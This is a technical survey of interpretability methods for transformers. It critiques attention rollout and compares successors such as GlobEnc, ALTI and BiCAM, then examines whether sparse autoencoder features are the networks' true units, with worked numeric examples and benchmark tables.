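Token 2 can still affect the output by reducing how much of token 1's value vector the head adds. Attention weights must add up to 1, so without token 2, token 1 would give all its attention to itself, and the head would add ten times as much of that vector. Rollout's 0.70 doesn't measure this effect, though. If token 1's value vector were also zero, removing token 2 would change nothing, but rollout would still give token 2 the same 0.70.

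### What else the product leaves out

Even when every value vector has the same length, the attention matrices don't show where in the stream a head's output matrix sends the material, or how strongly. Averaging the heads hides these differences between them, as in the earlier example of two heads that had equal attention weights but very different effects. The attention matrices also omit the MLP, which then processes each position and may amplify one token's material or erase another's, and normalisation, which rescales the whole vector.

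Rollout includes the skip connection but gives it a fixed weight of one half in each layer. In a 12-layer model, this implies that only $0.5^{12}$, or about 0.02%, of a final vector came through the skip connections alone. If the true share were 0.8 per layer, the figure would be 6.9%. In BERT, the skip connection usually carries more than half, because heads and skip connections add vectors of very different lengths.

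Rollout also can't show that a token counted against the output, because every entry in its matrices is zero or positive. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's examples, the model correctly predicted a singular verb after a phrase with "article" as its subject and "systems" as a distractor. Rollout and flow gave both nouns relatively high scores. These scores may well describe correctly where information came from, but they don't show whether "systems" helped or hurt the prediction.

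Finally, rollout does not account for the classifier applied to the last layer, so if a photograph shows an elephant and a zebra, it produces the same map whether the class being explained is "elephant" or "zebra".

### Different weights, same output

Even a single head's attention weights may not reliably describe what that head did. Brunner and colleagues proved that for long inputs, many other sets of weights would have produced exactly the same output.

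Let row $j$ of a matrix $T$ be the vector that the head would add if it gave all its attention to token $j$. With attention weights $a$, the head adds $aT$. Each head passes information from a token through a value vector of $d_v$ numbers, so the rows of $T$ span at most $d_v$ dimensions. If the number of tokens $n$ is larger than $d_v$, some rows are linear combinations of others, and the weights can change in at least $n - d_v$ independent directions without changing $aT$. The set of all such directions is called the *null space*.

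The new weights should also add up to 1, which removes one direction and leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$. They can't be negative, but the original weights come from a softmax, which never gives exactly zero, so a small enough change keeps them all positive. In BERT's heads, $d_v$ is 64, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 free directions.

A head with a single number per value vector makes this easy to check. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3:

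| Attention to the three tokens | Output |
|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | 0.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 2 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 + 0 + 1.5 = 2 |
| (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 0.01 + 1.96 + 0.03 = 2 |

The last two rows would make opposite heatmaps, but later layers couldn't tell them apart.

The proof's relevance to explanations is limited because it holds the value vectors fixed and changes the weights freely, whereas the network computed one particular set of weights from its input. Those weights help predict what would happen if a token's value vector changed. The proof does show that the head's output doesn't determine the weights, so one can't argue that the output required the head to attend to a given token.

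Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the attention weights that lies in the null space, and called the rest *effective attention*. In BERT, this removed at least one misleading pattern, a peak in the middle layers' raw attention to the marker that separates sentences. Earlier researchers had suspected that attention to this marker did nothing. Raw and effective attention are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and become less correlated as texts get longer.

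Effective attention is the smallest set of weights that would produce the head's output, so it can differ from the attention the head gave each token. It tends to favor tokens with large values, because a small weight on them has more effect on the output. In the three-token example, all three rows have the same effective attention, (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). Token 3 gets the largest score even in the last row, where the head gave it only 1% of its attention. The scores can also be negative and needn't add up to 1.

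### The pull of early tokens

Abnar and Zuidema tested models in which every position can attend to the whole text. Most current language models use a *causal mask*, which hides later positions from earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this mask would bias rollout and flow towards early tokens.

Suppose a text has three tokens and every position divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see. These heads have no preference for any token. The rollout scores for the last position are:

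| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The first position can attend only to itself, so any credit that reaches it stays there. With enough layers, nearly all the credit ends up at the first token. Abnar and Zuidema recommended adjusting the weights for how many tokens each position can attend to, but this wouldn't address the separate problem of attention sinks.

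### A collapse that does not happen

Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, studied what happens to rollout matrices in deep models. The *Dobrushin coefficient* measures how different the rows of a matrix are:

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,j} \sum_k |R_{ik} - R_{jk}|$$

The coefficient compares the two most dissimilar rows. It is 1 when two positions draw on entirely different tokens and 0 when all positions draw on the same tokens in the same proportions. In the example with the zero value vector, it is 0.55 after one layer and 0.30 after two.

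For the 24-layer DINOv2-L, the coefficient of the rollout matrix averaged over 512 images was 0.0022, so the sources of any two positions in that matrix differ by at most 0.22% of the total. Averaging over images lowers the coefficient, but Rola's figures imply that its mean for single images was still at most 0.065. The rollout map for a patch on a dog's ear would look almost the same as the map for a patch of sky.

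DINOv2's patch vectors work well for outlining objects and estimating depth, which need a separate answer for each pixel. The model would be useless for such tasks if the vectors had become this similar. Rola concludes that something outside the rollout calculation keeps the vectors distinct. The candidates include the value matrices, the MLPs, normalisation and the skip connection. The skip connection is a candidate because DINOv2 scales each layer's additions by learned factors, whereas rollout weights them by one half.

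A value matrix could make the vectors at two positions different even when their rollout rows are the same. Suppose two tokens attend only to each other. Both rows of the rollout matrix are then (½, ½), so the coefficient is 0. But if the head writes what it copies into empty coordinates, position 1 holds "token 1, then token 2" and position 2 holds "token 2, then token 1". The vectors differ even though the shares are equal, as rollout predicts. A near-zero coefficient therefore doesn't prove that rollout's shares are wrong, but it does mean that rollout can't explain why two patches ended up with different content.

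Rola's main theorem is about how much the skip connection slows this mixing. One layer's coefficient can be no larger than

$$\kappa\big(\tfrac12(I + A)\big) \le \tfrac12\big(1 + \kappa(A)\big)$$

The bound equals the true value if, for some pair of positions whose attention differs the most, each attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. The two tokens that attend only to each other don't meet this condition, so their bound is 1 while the true value is 0. In DINOv2 models, the patches of almost every image met the condition at every layer.

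Researchers often average attention over many inputs to describe what a layer typically does, but averaging can change whether the condition holds. In ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, the averaged attention met the condition at layers 7 to 11, although between 27% and 88% of individual images failed it at those layers. In the language model RoBERTa, 509 of 512 texts met it at layer 8 when Rola included the special markers, but their average did not. Whether a layer's average attention meets the condition therefore doesn't establish whether most individual inputs do.

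### Measuring what the heads move

The most direct fix is to replace each attention weight with the length of the vector that the head adds, so a token with a zero value vector gets zero. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) builds on earlier work of this kind. For each pair of positions, it adds up the vectors from all heads before measuring the length, so heads that add longer vectors count for more. It also includes the layer's two normalisation steps and the skip connection's vector, so the skip connection's share is measured instead of fixed at one half. It then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does.

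They fine-tuned BERT on sentiment analysis, natural language inference and hate speech detection. The table shows the rank correlation with gradient times input, using the L2 norm for each token.

| What they multiplied across layers | Sentiment | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, skip share of one half (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured skip share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
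| Vector lengths, no skip connection | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths with the skip vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same plus the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same plus both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Correcting the skip share alone gave a large improvement, and so did using vector lengths. But adding the first normalisation step without the second removed the gain. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two steps have extreme weights in the same coordinates with opposite effects, and they suspect that these effects partly cancel. Including a component in an explanation can apparently make it worse if the explanation omits another component that undoes its effect.

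These correlations don't show that GlobEnc finds the words the model used. GlobEnc's scores and the measure they are compared with are both norms, which ignore cancellation. GlobEnc also leaves out the MLP's direct effect, because a nonlinear function of a sum doesn't split into one part per token.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, changed how to score each part. Their method, ALTI, asks how close each token's part comes to the whole. If $y_i$ is the output at position $i$ and $t_{ij}$ is the part that came from position $j$, the score is proportional to

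$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{ij} \rVert_1\big)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. This depends less on a few extreme coordinates than the L2 norm does. Suppose three parts add up to (4, 2):

| Part | Share by L2 norm | Share by ALTI |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 63% | 83% |
| (−1, 1) | 22% | 0% |
| (1, 0) | 15% | 17% |

The middle part moves one coordinate away from the result by as much as it moves the other toward it. Scoring by length gives this part a larger share than the last part, while ALTI gives it none. But setting a score to zero hides how strongly a part worked against the result.

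Ferrando and colleagues compared the methods by removing the top-ranked words (comprehensiveness, where higher is better) and by keeping only those words (sufficiency, where lower is better). For BERT on two sets of film reviews, the results were:

| Method | Short reviews: removing | Short reviews: keeping | Long reviews: removing | Long reviews: keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 |
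| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.207 | 0.117 |
| Integrated Gradients (L2 norm) | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 |

Rollout came last on every measure. GlobEnc did much better but still trailed Integrated Gradients, even though it had correlated highly with gradients in the earlier tests. ALTI came first, which is surprising because, like rollout, it ignores the classifier and the class. One reason may be that these tasks have only two possible answers, so the same words matter for both. For example, a word that is strong evidence for "positive" is also strong evidence against "negative".

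### Following the class as well

ALTI and GlobEnc treat the attention weights as fixed, so they miss the way a token can affect the output by drawing attention away from other tokens. AttnLRP, a more recent method, also traces how the model computed the weights. It works backwards from the score of one class, dividing that score among the units that produced it. At each head, it assigns half of the credit to the value vectors and half to the attention weights. It then passes the second half back through a linear approximation of the softmax to the query and key vectors. These splits preserve the total, but the equal division is a convention, and another rule would give different token scores with the same total.

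Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, kept both the class and the sign. Their method, BiCAM, computes the gradient of the class score with respect to what each head adds at the class token. It multiplies this gradient by each patch's value vector and by the attention the patch received:

$$\text{score}_j = \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{value}_j \cdot \text{gradient}) \times \text{attention}_j$$

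A patch whose value vector is zero gets a score of zero, and a patch that lowers the class score gets a negative score. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the elephant had positive scores and the zebra negative ones for the class "elephant", and the signs reversed for "zebra".

BiCAM adds up the layers instead of multiplying them. It credits whatever the class token read at position $j$ in layer 10 to patch $j$, as though nothing had moved there from other patches in the first nine layers. If information about a car has moved to a patch of sky and the class token reads it there, BiCAM credits the sky. Rollout has the opposite weakness, because it tracks this mixing but ignores what the vectors contain.

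Su and Luo use only the last two thirds of the layers, because early layers mostly encode features shared by many classes. On one dataset, this raised the maps' overlap with the outlines of objects from 0.28 to 0.37. But using all the layers scored slightly better (0.475 against 0.463) in a test that removed patches to check how well the maps reflect what the model uses.

### Why recent comparisons disagree

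Three studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about rollout for images. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) reported favourable results in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer to sort silicon wafers into nine classes (eight defect patterns and one class for wafers without defects). They blacked out pixels in the order of each map's scores and averaged the probability of the predicted class over the course of the removal. A lower average indicates a better map.

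| Order of removal, same transformer | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.21 |
| Attention in the last layer only | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.48 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.49 |

Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely each method follows the model's own mechanism. Rollout uses the matrices that carry information to the class token, while Grad-CAM reconstructs importance from gradients. But RISE scored 0.09 without using the model's internals. It hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records the model's confidence each time.

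Grad-CAM's poor result may also be due to the layer where its gradients were taken. The classifier in such a transformer reads only the class token, so the final patch vectors have no effect on the score and their gradients are zero. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, avoided this by taking the gradients slightly earlier, at the input to the last layer's first normalisation. Jia and colleagues show an example in which Grad-CAM's map for the transformer is blank, and Grad-CAM scored about the same as random. A blank map doesn't rank the pixels, so the order in which they are removed is effectively arbitrary. If so, the result is evidence only that rollout beats a Grad-CAM map that has failed.

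Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on 1,000 photographs. They could apply rollout to only one of their eight models, ViT-B/16, because the others have no class token that attends to the whole image. They measured how much each map changed when the input changed slightly, and how often its brightest point fell inside a box around the object.

| Method on ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity to small changes (lower is more stable) | Brightest point inside the box |
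|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.09 | 64% |
| RISE | 0.19 | 73% |
| AttnLRP | 0.93 | 83% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.11 | 64% |
| Grad-CAM | 1.94 | 93% |
| Random point | n/a | 61% |

Rollout was the most stable method but located objects barely better than chance. Stability alone is weak evidence, because a map that never changed would get a perfect stability score. Rola's analysis suggests a reason for both results. If the rows of the rollout matrix are nearly identical, the class token's map mostly shows which patches receive attention from all tokens, and little of what the class token attended to. Rola measured this similarity between rows in DINOv2 models, so the explanation remains a guess for ViT-B/16. Poor localization also doesn't prove that a map misrepresents the model, as the watermark example showed.

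Su and Luo tested more directly what the model used. They removed all 196 patches of each image one by one, once starting with the highest-ranked and once with the lowest-ranked, and took the difference between the two average results. A larger difference indicates a better ranking.

| Method on ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
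| Relevance propagation (older than AttnLRP) | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AG-CAM (attention times gradients) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

BiCAM is Su and Luo's own method, but rollout also scored below both older methods on every dataset. Rollout reached about 70% of BiCAM's score on ImageNet, where most photographs have one main subject, but only 32% and 41% on images with two classes of object, as one would expect from a method that doesn't account for which object the question is about. Measured by overlap with object outlines, however, rollout beat the older relevance propagation on ImageNet (0.36 against 0.20) and narrowly on COCO.

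The wafer images suit rollout unusually well. Each has a single label and a plain background, so whatever the class token attends to is likely to be the defect. Painting part of a wafer black is also a natural way to remove it, because the empty background is black. When Jia and colleagues replaced the removed pixels with a blurred version instead, rollout's score rose from 0.22 to 0.69 on the same model. The wafer model and ViT-B/16 both have 12 layers, so depth can't explain the conflict.

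Much of the remaining variation in rollout's results comes from which method it is compared with. Rollout tends to outperform raw attention from the last layer. It did so in Abnar and Zuidema's first experiment, on the wafers, and when Jia and colleagues tested a pretrained transformer on photographs of damaged products (0.77 against 0.86). RISE outperformed rollout on both the wafers and the products, and in Su and Luo's tests so did every method that used the gradient or relevance of a particular class.

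## Neurons and learned features as units

Attention rollout and its successors trace where information came from, but they don't describe what a vector contains. To describe that, researchers split the vector into neurons or dictionary features and give each one a meaning. In both cases, they can attach the wrong label to a correct measurement.

Researchers first hoped that each neuron would have one meaning. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that this failed because of *polysemanticity*, where one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Suppose a neuron responds to both French text and computer code but is labeled "French". If the neuron affects a prediction about a Python script, the explanation will attribute the prediction to French, even though the script contains none.

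### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemanticity is *superposition*. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, even though the directions then have to overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the vector as

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

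where the $f_j$ are the directions of $m$ features, and $m$ is much larger than the number of neurons. The amounts $a_j$ are never negative, and most of them are zero on any given input.

The smallest example has two neurons and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. A later layer computes each feature's value by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the products and setting negative totals to zero.

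| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readings for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Two neurons can store three features without error if only one feature is active at a time. If two are active, both readings fall by half, and if all three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only for features that rarely occur together.

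The label "A" would describe only part of what neuron 1 does. The neuron is positive only when A is present, and setting it to zero removes A completely, but this also lowers the reading for B or C from 1 to 0.75.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, use a condition from signal processing for when overlapping directions remain distinguishable:

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$$

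Here $\mu$ is the largest absolute overlap between any two directions, and $K$ is the largest number of features active at once. If overlap is the ordinary cosine, $\mu$ is 0.5 in the example. The limit on $\mu$ is 1 for one active feature and ⅓ for two, so the example meets the condition with one active feature but not with two, as the table suggests. Hu and colleagues measure overlap with a version of the cosine adapted to the model's own activations. By their measure, the neurons of three language models were much harder to tell apart than learned features.

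Still, a neuron can be a unit of computation inside an MLP, because the network can use it as a variable even when a one-word label describes it poorly.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to reproduce the vectors from one layer of a larger network while using only a few features at a time. Its encoder turns a vector $x$ into a list of feature activations $z$, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat x$:

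$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one dictionary feature. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the decoder determines what it adds to the vector. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

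The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises feature activity. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Two common variants control the number of active features differently. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

This method assumes that every vector is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list. It also assumes that the network uses the sparsest accurate sum, although the loss does not depend on what later layers do with the vector.

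The second assumption can easily fail. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as two directions of length 1 at right angles. A dictionary with a feature for each would reconstruct a blue square with two activations of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single "blue square" feature halfway between them would reconstruct the vector just as well with an activation of only 1.41, so the loss is lower with the combined feature. Leask and colleagues point out that with three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary might learn nine combinations instead of the six basic features.

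*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) describes a more general tension, in which autoencoders that reconstruct accurately with few features often fail to learn features that each have a single meaning.

### Small dictionaries miss features, large ones combine them

Leask and colleagues tested whether any dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features. They trained eight autoencoders, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

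Their first technique, *stitching*, adds features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it gets worse, the reconstruction now includes the same information twice. Features mostly improved the reconstruction when their cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By that cutoff, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest.

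One of the new features responded to the phrase "make sure". Reconstruction error was higher on inputs where this feature was active than on other inputs, by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one. Small dictionaries therefore leave things out instead of just describing them more coarsely.

The second technique, the *meta-autoencoder*, tests whether features can be split. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on another autoencoder's feature directions instead of on the network's vectors. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 features on a dictionary of 49,152 features, and it split them into about four parts each. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the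 time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. The remaining 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Like the first autoencoder, the meta-autoencoder is trained to favor sums with few terms, so its parts aren't necessarily the network's basic units either. The result shows that a large dictionary contains structure that isn't visible in a flat list of features, but not whether GPT-2's later layers use "Einstein" as a whole or use the parts.

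### Splitting and absorption

Leask and colleagues also describe an earlier case of *feature splitting*. One dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a larger dictionary had separate features for letters, digits and encoded plain text. If a model's behaviour depends on base64 in general, the larger dictionary will divide the effect among the three features.

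*Absorption* is harder to notice because the general feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a "math" feature that is inactive on algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature is active instead. The algebra direction can include the math direction, so one active feature represents both. Ablating the "math" feature on an algebra problem would then change nothing, even if the model relied on recognising that the text was mathematical.

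Tian and colleagues measured how often such gaps occur, whatever their cause. They sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and were able to test 2,061 of them. For each one, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated the feature, asked for ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. Of the 1,347 features with a very accurate description, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

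Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from texts that did activate it, compared with 83% for real activating texts, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures. The rest of the 10,000 sampled features were too rare to test or needed more context, so the figures may not hold for the whole dictionary. Larger dictionaries had lower average reliability.

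### Same network, different features

If dictionary features were the network's own units, retraining the autoencoder from different starting weights should find the same ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed for the starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

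About 52% of features were stable, recurring in nearly every run, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

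But unstable features can still reflect real structure in the network. Suppose a network arranges the days of the week in a circle on a plane. One autoencoder might cover the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. The closest directions from the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none of the features count as recurring, even though both sets span the same plane.

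Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, where the main directions among one run's unstable features closely approximated the unstable features in other runs. They also made artificial data with 80 unrestricted features and 20 confined to a plane. The unrestricted features recurred almost every time, and the confined ones only about a quarter of the time.

The shared subspace in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so identifying their subspace rules out only a modest part of that space. Even so, the network was identical in all 96 runs, so a feature that appears with only some autoencoder seeds is unlikely to be one of the network's own variables, though the subspace containing it may be.

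### Comparing learned features with random ones

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual evaluations of an autoencoder's feature dictionary would detect incorrect features. They built artificial 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder found the right features.

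In a real network nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose training was restricted. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. One restricted version kept its feature directions at their random starting values, and another kept its encoder weights at theirs. A third could adjust its feature directions but had to keep each one at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The editing test in the table measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

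| Version | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The version kept near its random start almost matched the fully trained one. It also did nearly as well (0.88 against 0.90) when a language model used automatic descriptions of the features to predict which texts activate them.

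This version is only partly random, because a cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction leaves 36% of a feature direction's squared length free to change. Two random directions in a space with Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a feature could start anywhere and still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target. This version's success shows that the tests don't separate rough matches from close ones. The fully random directions did clearly worse on both measures in the table, so learning the directions mattered.

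Fully random directions were as good as fully trained ones at isolating a known concept, such as a person's profession, in a single feature. Both scored 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

Retraining an autoencoder with different random seeds is a better test of its features than scoring their descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred across seeds, but the features could still get high description scores. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

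### Different triggers, same effect

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (October 2026) asked whether the features that matter most in an explanation are also the clearest. They want a dictionary to be a set of *atomic interpretable units*, matched one to one with concepts. They evaluated more than 600 autoencoders and ranked each one's features by *dominance*, a feature's average share of the total activation.

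Each feature was scored by giving a language model the feature's description and asking it to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the feature. Guessing would get the exact order right 17% of the time. Accuracy was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and it didn't appear in two of the seven types of autoencoder. The most dominant features also had more near-duplicates, 1.64 times as many as the average active feature in the median autoencoder. Dominance measures activation, not effect on the output, so these results don't show that the most influential features are the least clear.

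In one case that did involve the output, a dictionary for Pythia-160M, a small language model, had one feature that responded to "the" and another that responded to possessives such as "whose". The first was active at 316 positions in the sample, the second at 57, and both at only 7. But their directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74.

Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts, at positions where neither feature was active. The directions raised the logit for "aim" by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their effects across the measured outputs were nearly parallel (cosine 0.94). These are two features judging by what activates them, but their effects on the output make them look more like two copies of one.

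Zhang and Wang call this *sharding*. Suppose one feature is active when colours come up in texts about clothes and another when they come up in texts about art, and both write nearly the same "colour" direction. An explanation of a text about clothes would credit the clothes feature, even if the model used only the colour direction.

### What "monosemantic" can mean

A *monosemantic* unit has a single meaning, but researchers test for this in different ways. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, identifies five criteria. The table applies them to the "blue square" feature, assuming it is active on every blue square and later layers use colour and shape separately to answer different questions.

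| Criterion | Does the "blue square" feature meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is active on a coherent set of inputs | Yes, only on blue squares |
| It reliably detects a concept | Yes, it is active on every blue square |
| A short description fits its behaviour | Yes, "blue square" |
| It plays a single causal role | No, it affects answers about colour and answers about shape |
| It can't be split into smaller parts | No, "blue" and "square" would also explain answers about blue circles and red squares |

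The paper argues that only the last two criteria define monosemanticity, and it refines them. A unit must correspond to a single variable with a causal role in the model's computation, and splitting the unit further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria provide inconclusive evidence or describe what makes a unit easier for people to understand.

The same feature can suit one purpose but not another, depending on the level of detail each requires. "Einstein" might be a good unit for studying which people a model recognises but a poor one for studying how it represents nationality.

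Many common tests cover only the first three criteria, and passing one of those doesn't guarantee passing another. For example, the 82 features that Tian and colleagues found had accurate descriptions but were unreliable detectors.

A unit can also be hard to describe from its inputs even though it has a single causal role. Suppose a network that adds numbers has a variable for whether to carry a one from the last column. It would be active for 17 + 25 and 38 + 44 but not for 11 + 12. A language model shown only examples of inputs that activate the variable might not identify what they have in common, although the variable's role is simple and exact.

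Detection and causal role therefore require separate evidence. Researchers can learn what activates a feature by changing the input, and what the feature does by changing it with the input fixed, although patching along a feature's direction has its own problems.

### Is there a true list of features?

The *strong feature hypothesis* holds that a network's whole computation consists of interacting features, each of which is a direction with one meaning that people can understand. If this were true, one could in principle list every feature of a model and look for dangerous ones. A weaker claim, that many concepts correspond to directions, has much more support.

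Some results favour the strong version. Half of GPT-2's dictionary features recur across seeds, and that half carries most of the useful signal. The failures of current dictionaries might also come from poor training methods, since some dictionaries do much better than others. Hu and colleagues proved that autoencoders with activation thresholds can find accurate and distinguishable features under certain conditions. They then built one that allows both positive and negative activations, and it explained 97% of the variance in Gemma 2 9B's activations on Wikipedia text. Their condition for distinguishable features held up to the 99.8th percentile, compared with the 49th for TopK.

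This is probably the best recent result for learned units, but it doesn't settle the question. Explained variance was misleading on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. The distinguishability score shows that the features can be told apart, but it doesn't involve the model's output. Hu and colleagues call this score "stability", but it doesn't measure whether the same features would return after retraining.

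One deeper objection to the strong hypothesis is that a large enough dictionary could have one feature for every training example, which would give a perfect reconstruction without explaining anything. Another is that a system can behave as if it knew something without having a variable for it. A chess program may choose a move because it scored best in a search through thousands of positions, with no internal quantity that represents the reason. Finding many clear features in a network doesn't show that the rest of its computation takes the same form.

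Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes to find the one that works best for the task. A small dictionary may be enough to detect chemistry texts, while telling individual elements apart may require a large one. Even "blue square" can be a good feature for testing a model case by case, if the model treats all blue squares alike. This approach doesn't require a single true list of features, but it limits what can be concluded. If an explanation changes with the dictionary size, it describes the model at one level of detail, and the claim should include the size. Leask and colleagues offer no rule for choosing the size in advance.

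### Features built from fillers and roles

In the tensor-product account, a unit is the product of a vector for a thing (the *filler*) and a vector for its *role*. This gives a different reason why dictionaries don't converge on one list of features. "Actor as subject" and "actor as object" have the same filler but different roles, and a dictionary would list them as separate features without showing the shared filler.

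Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, showed that this structure can account for dictionaries that work. They used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. For each of six models, they fitted one set of filler and role vectors to the model's sentence representations. Instead of training an autoencoder, they calculated its weights from those vectors, with one feature for each word-role pair.

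The calculated autoencoders explained 96% of the variance on average. Their features ranked sentences that contained the right pair above sentences that didn't 95 to 99.98% of the time. Ordinary autoencoders, trained without information about which pairs to detect, did so 73 to 98% of the time. Autoencoders trained with this information reached 97 to 99.99%, so the calculated ones were about as good.

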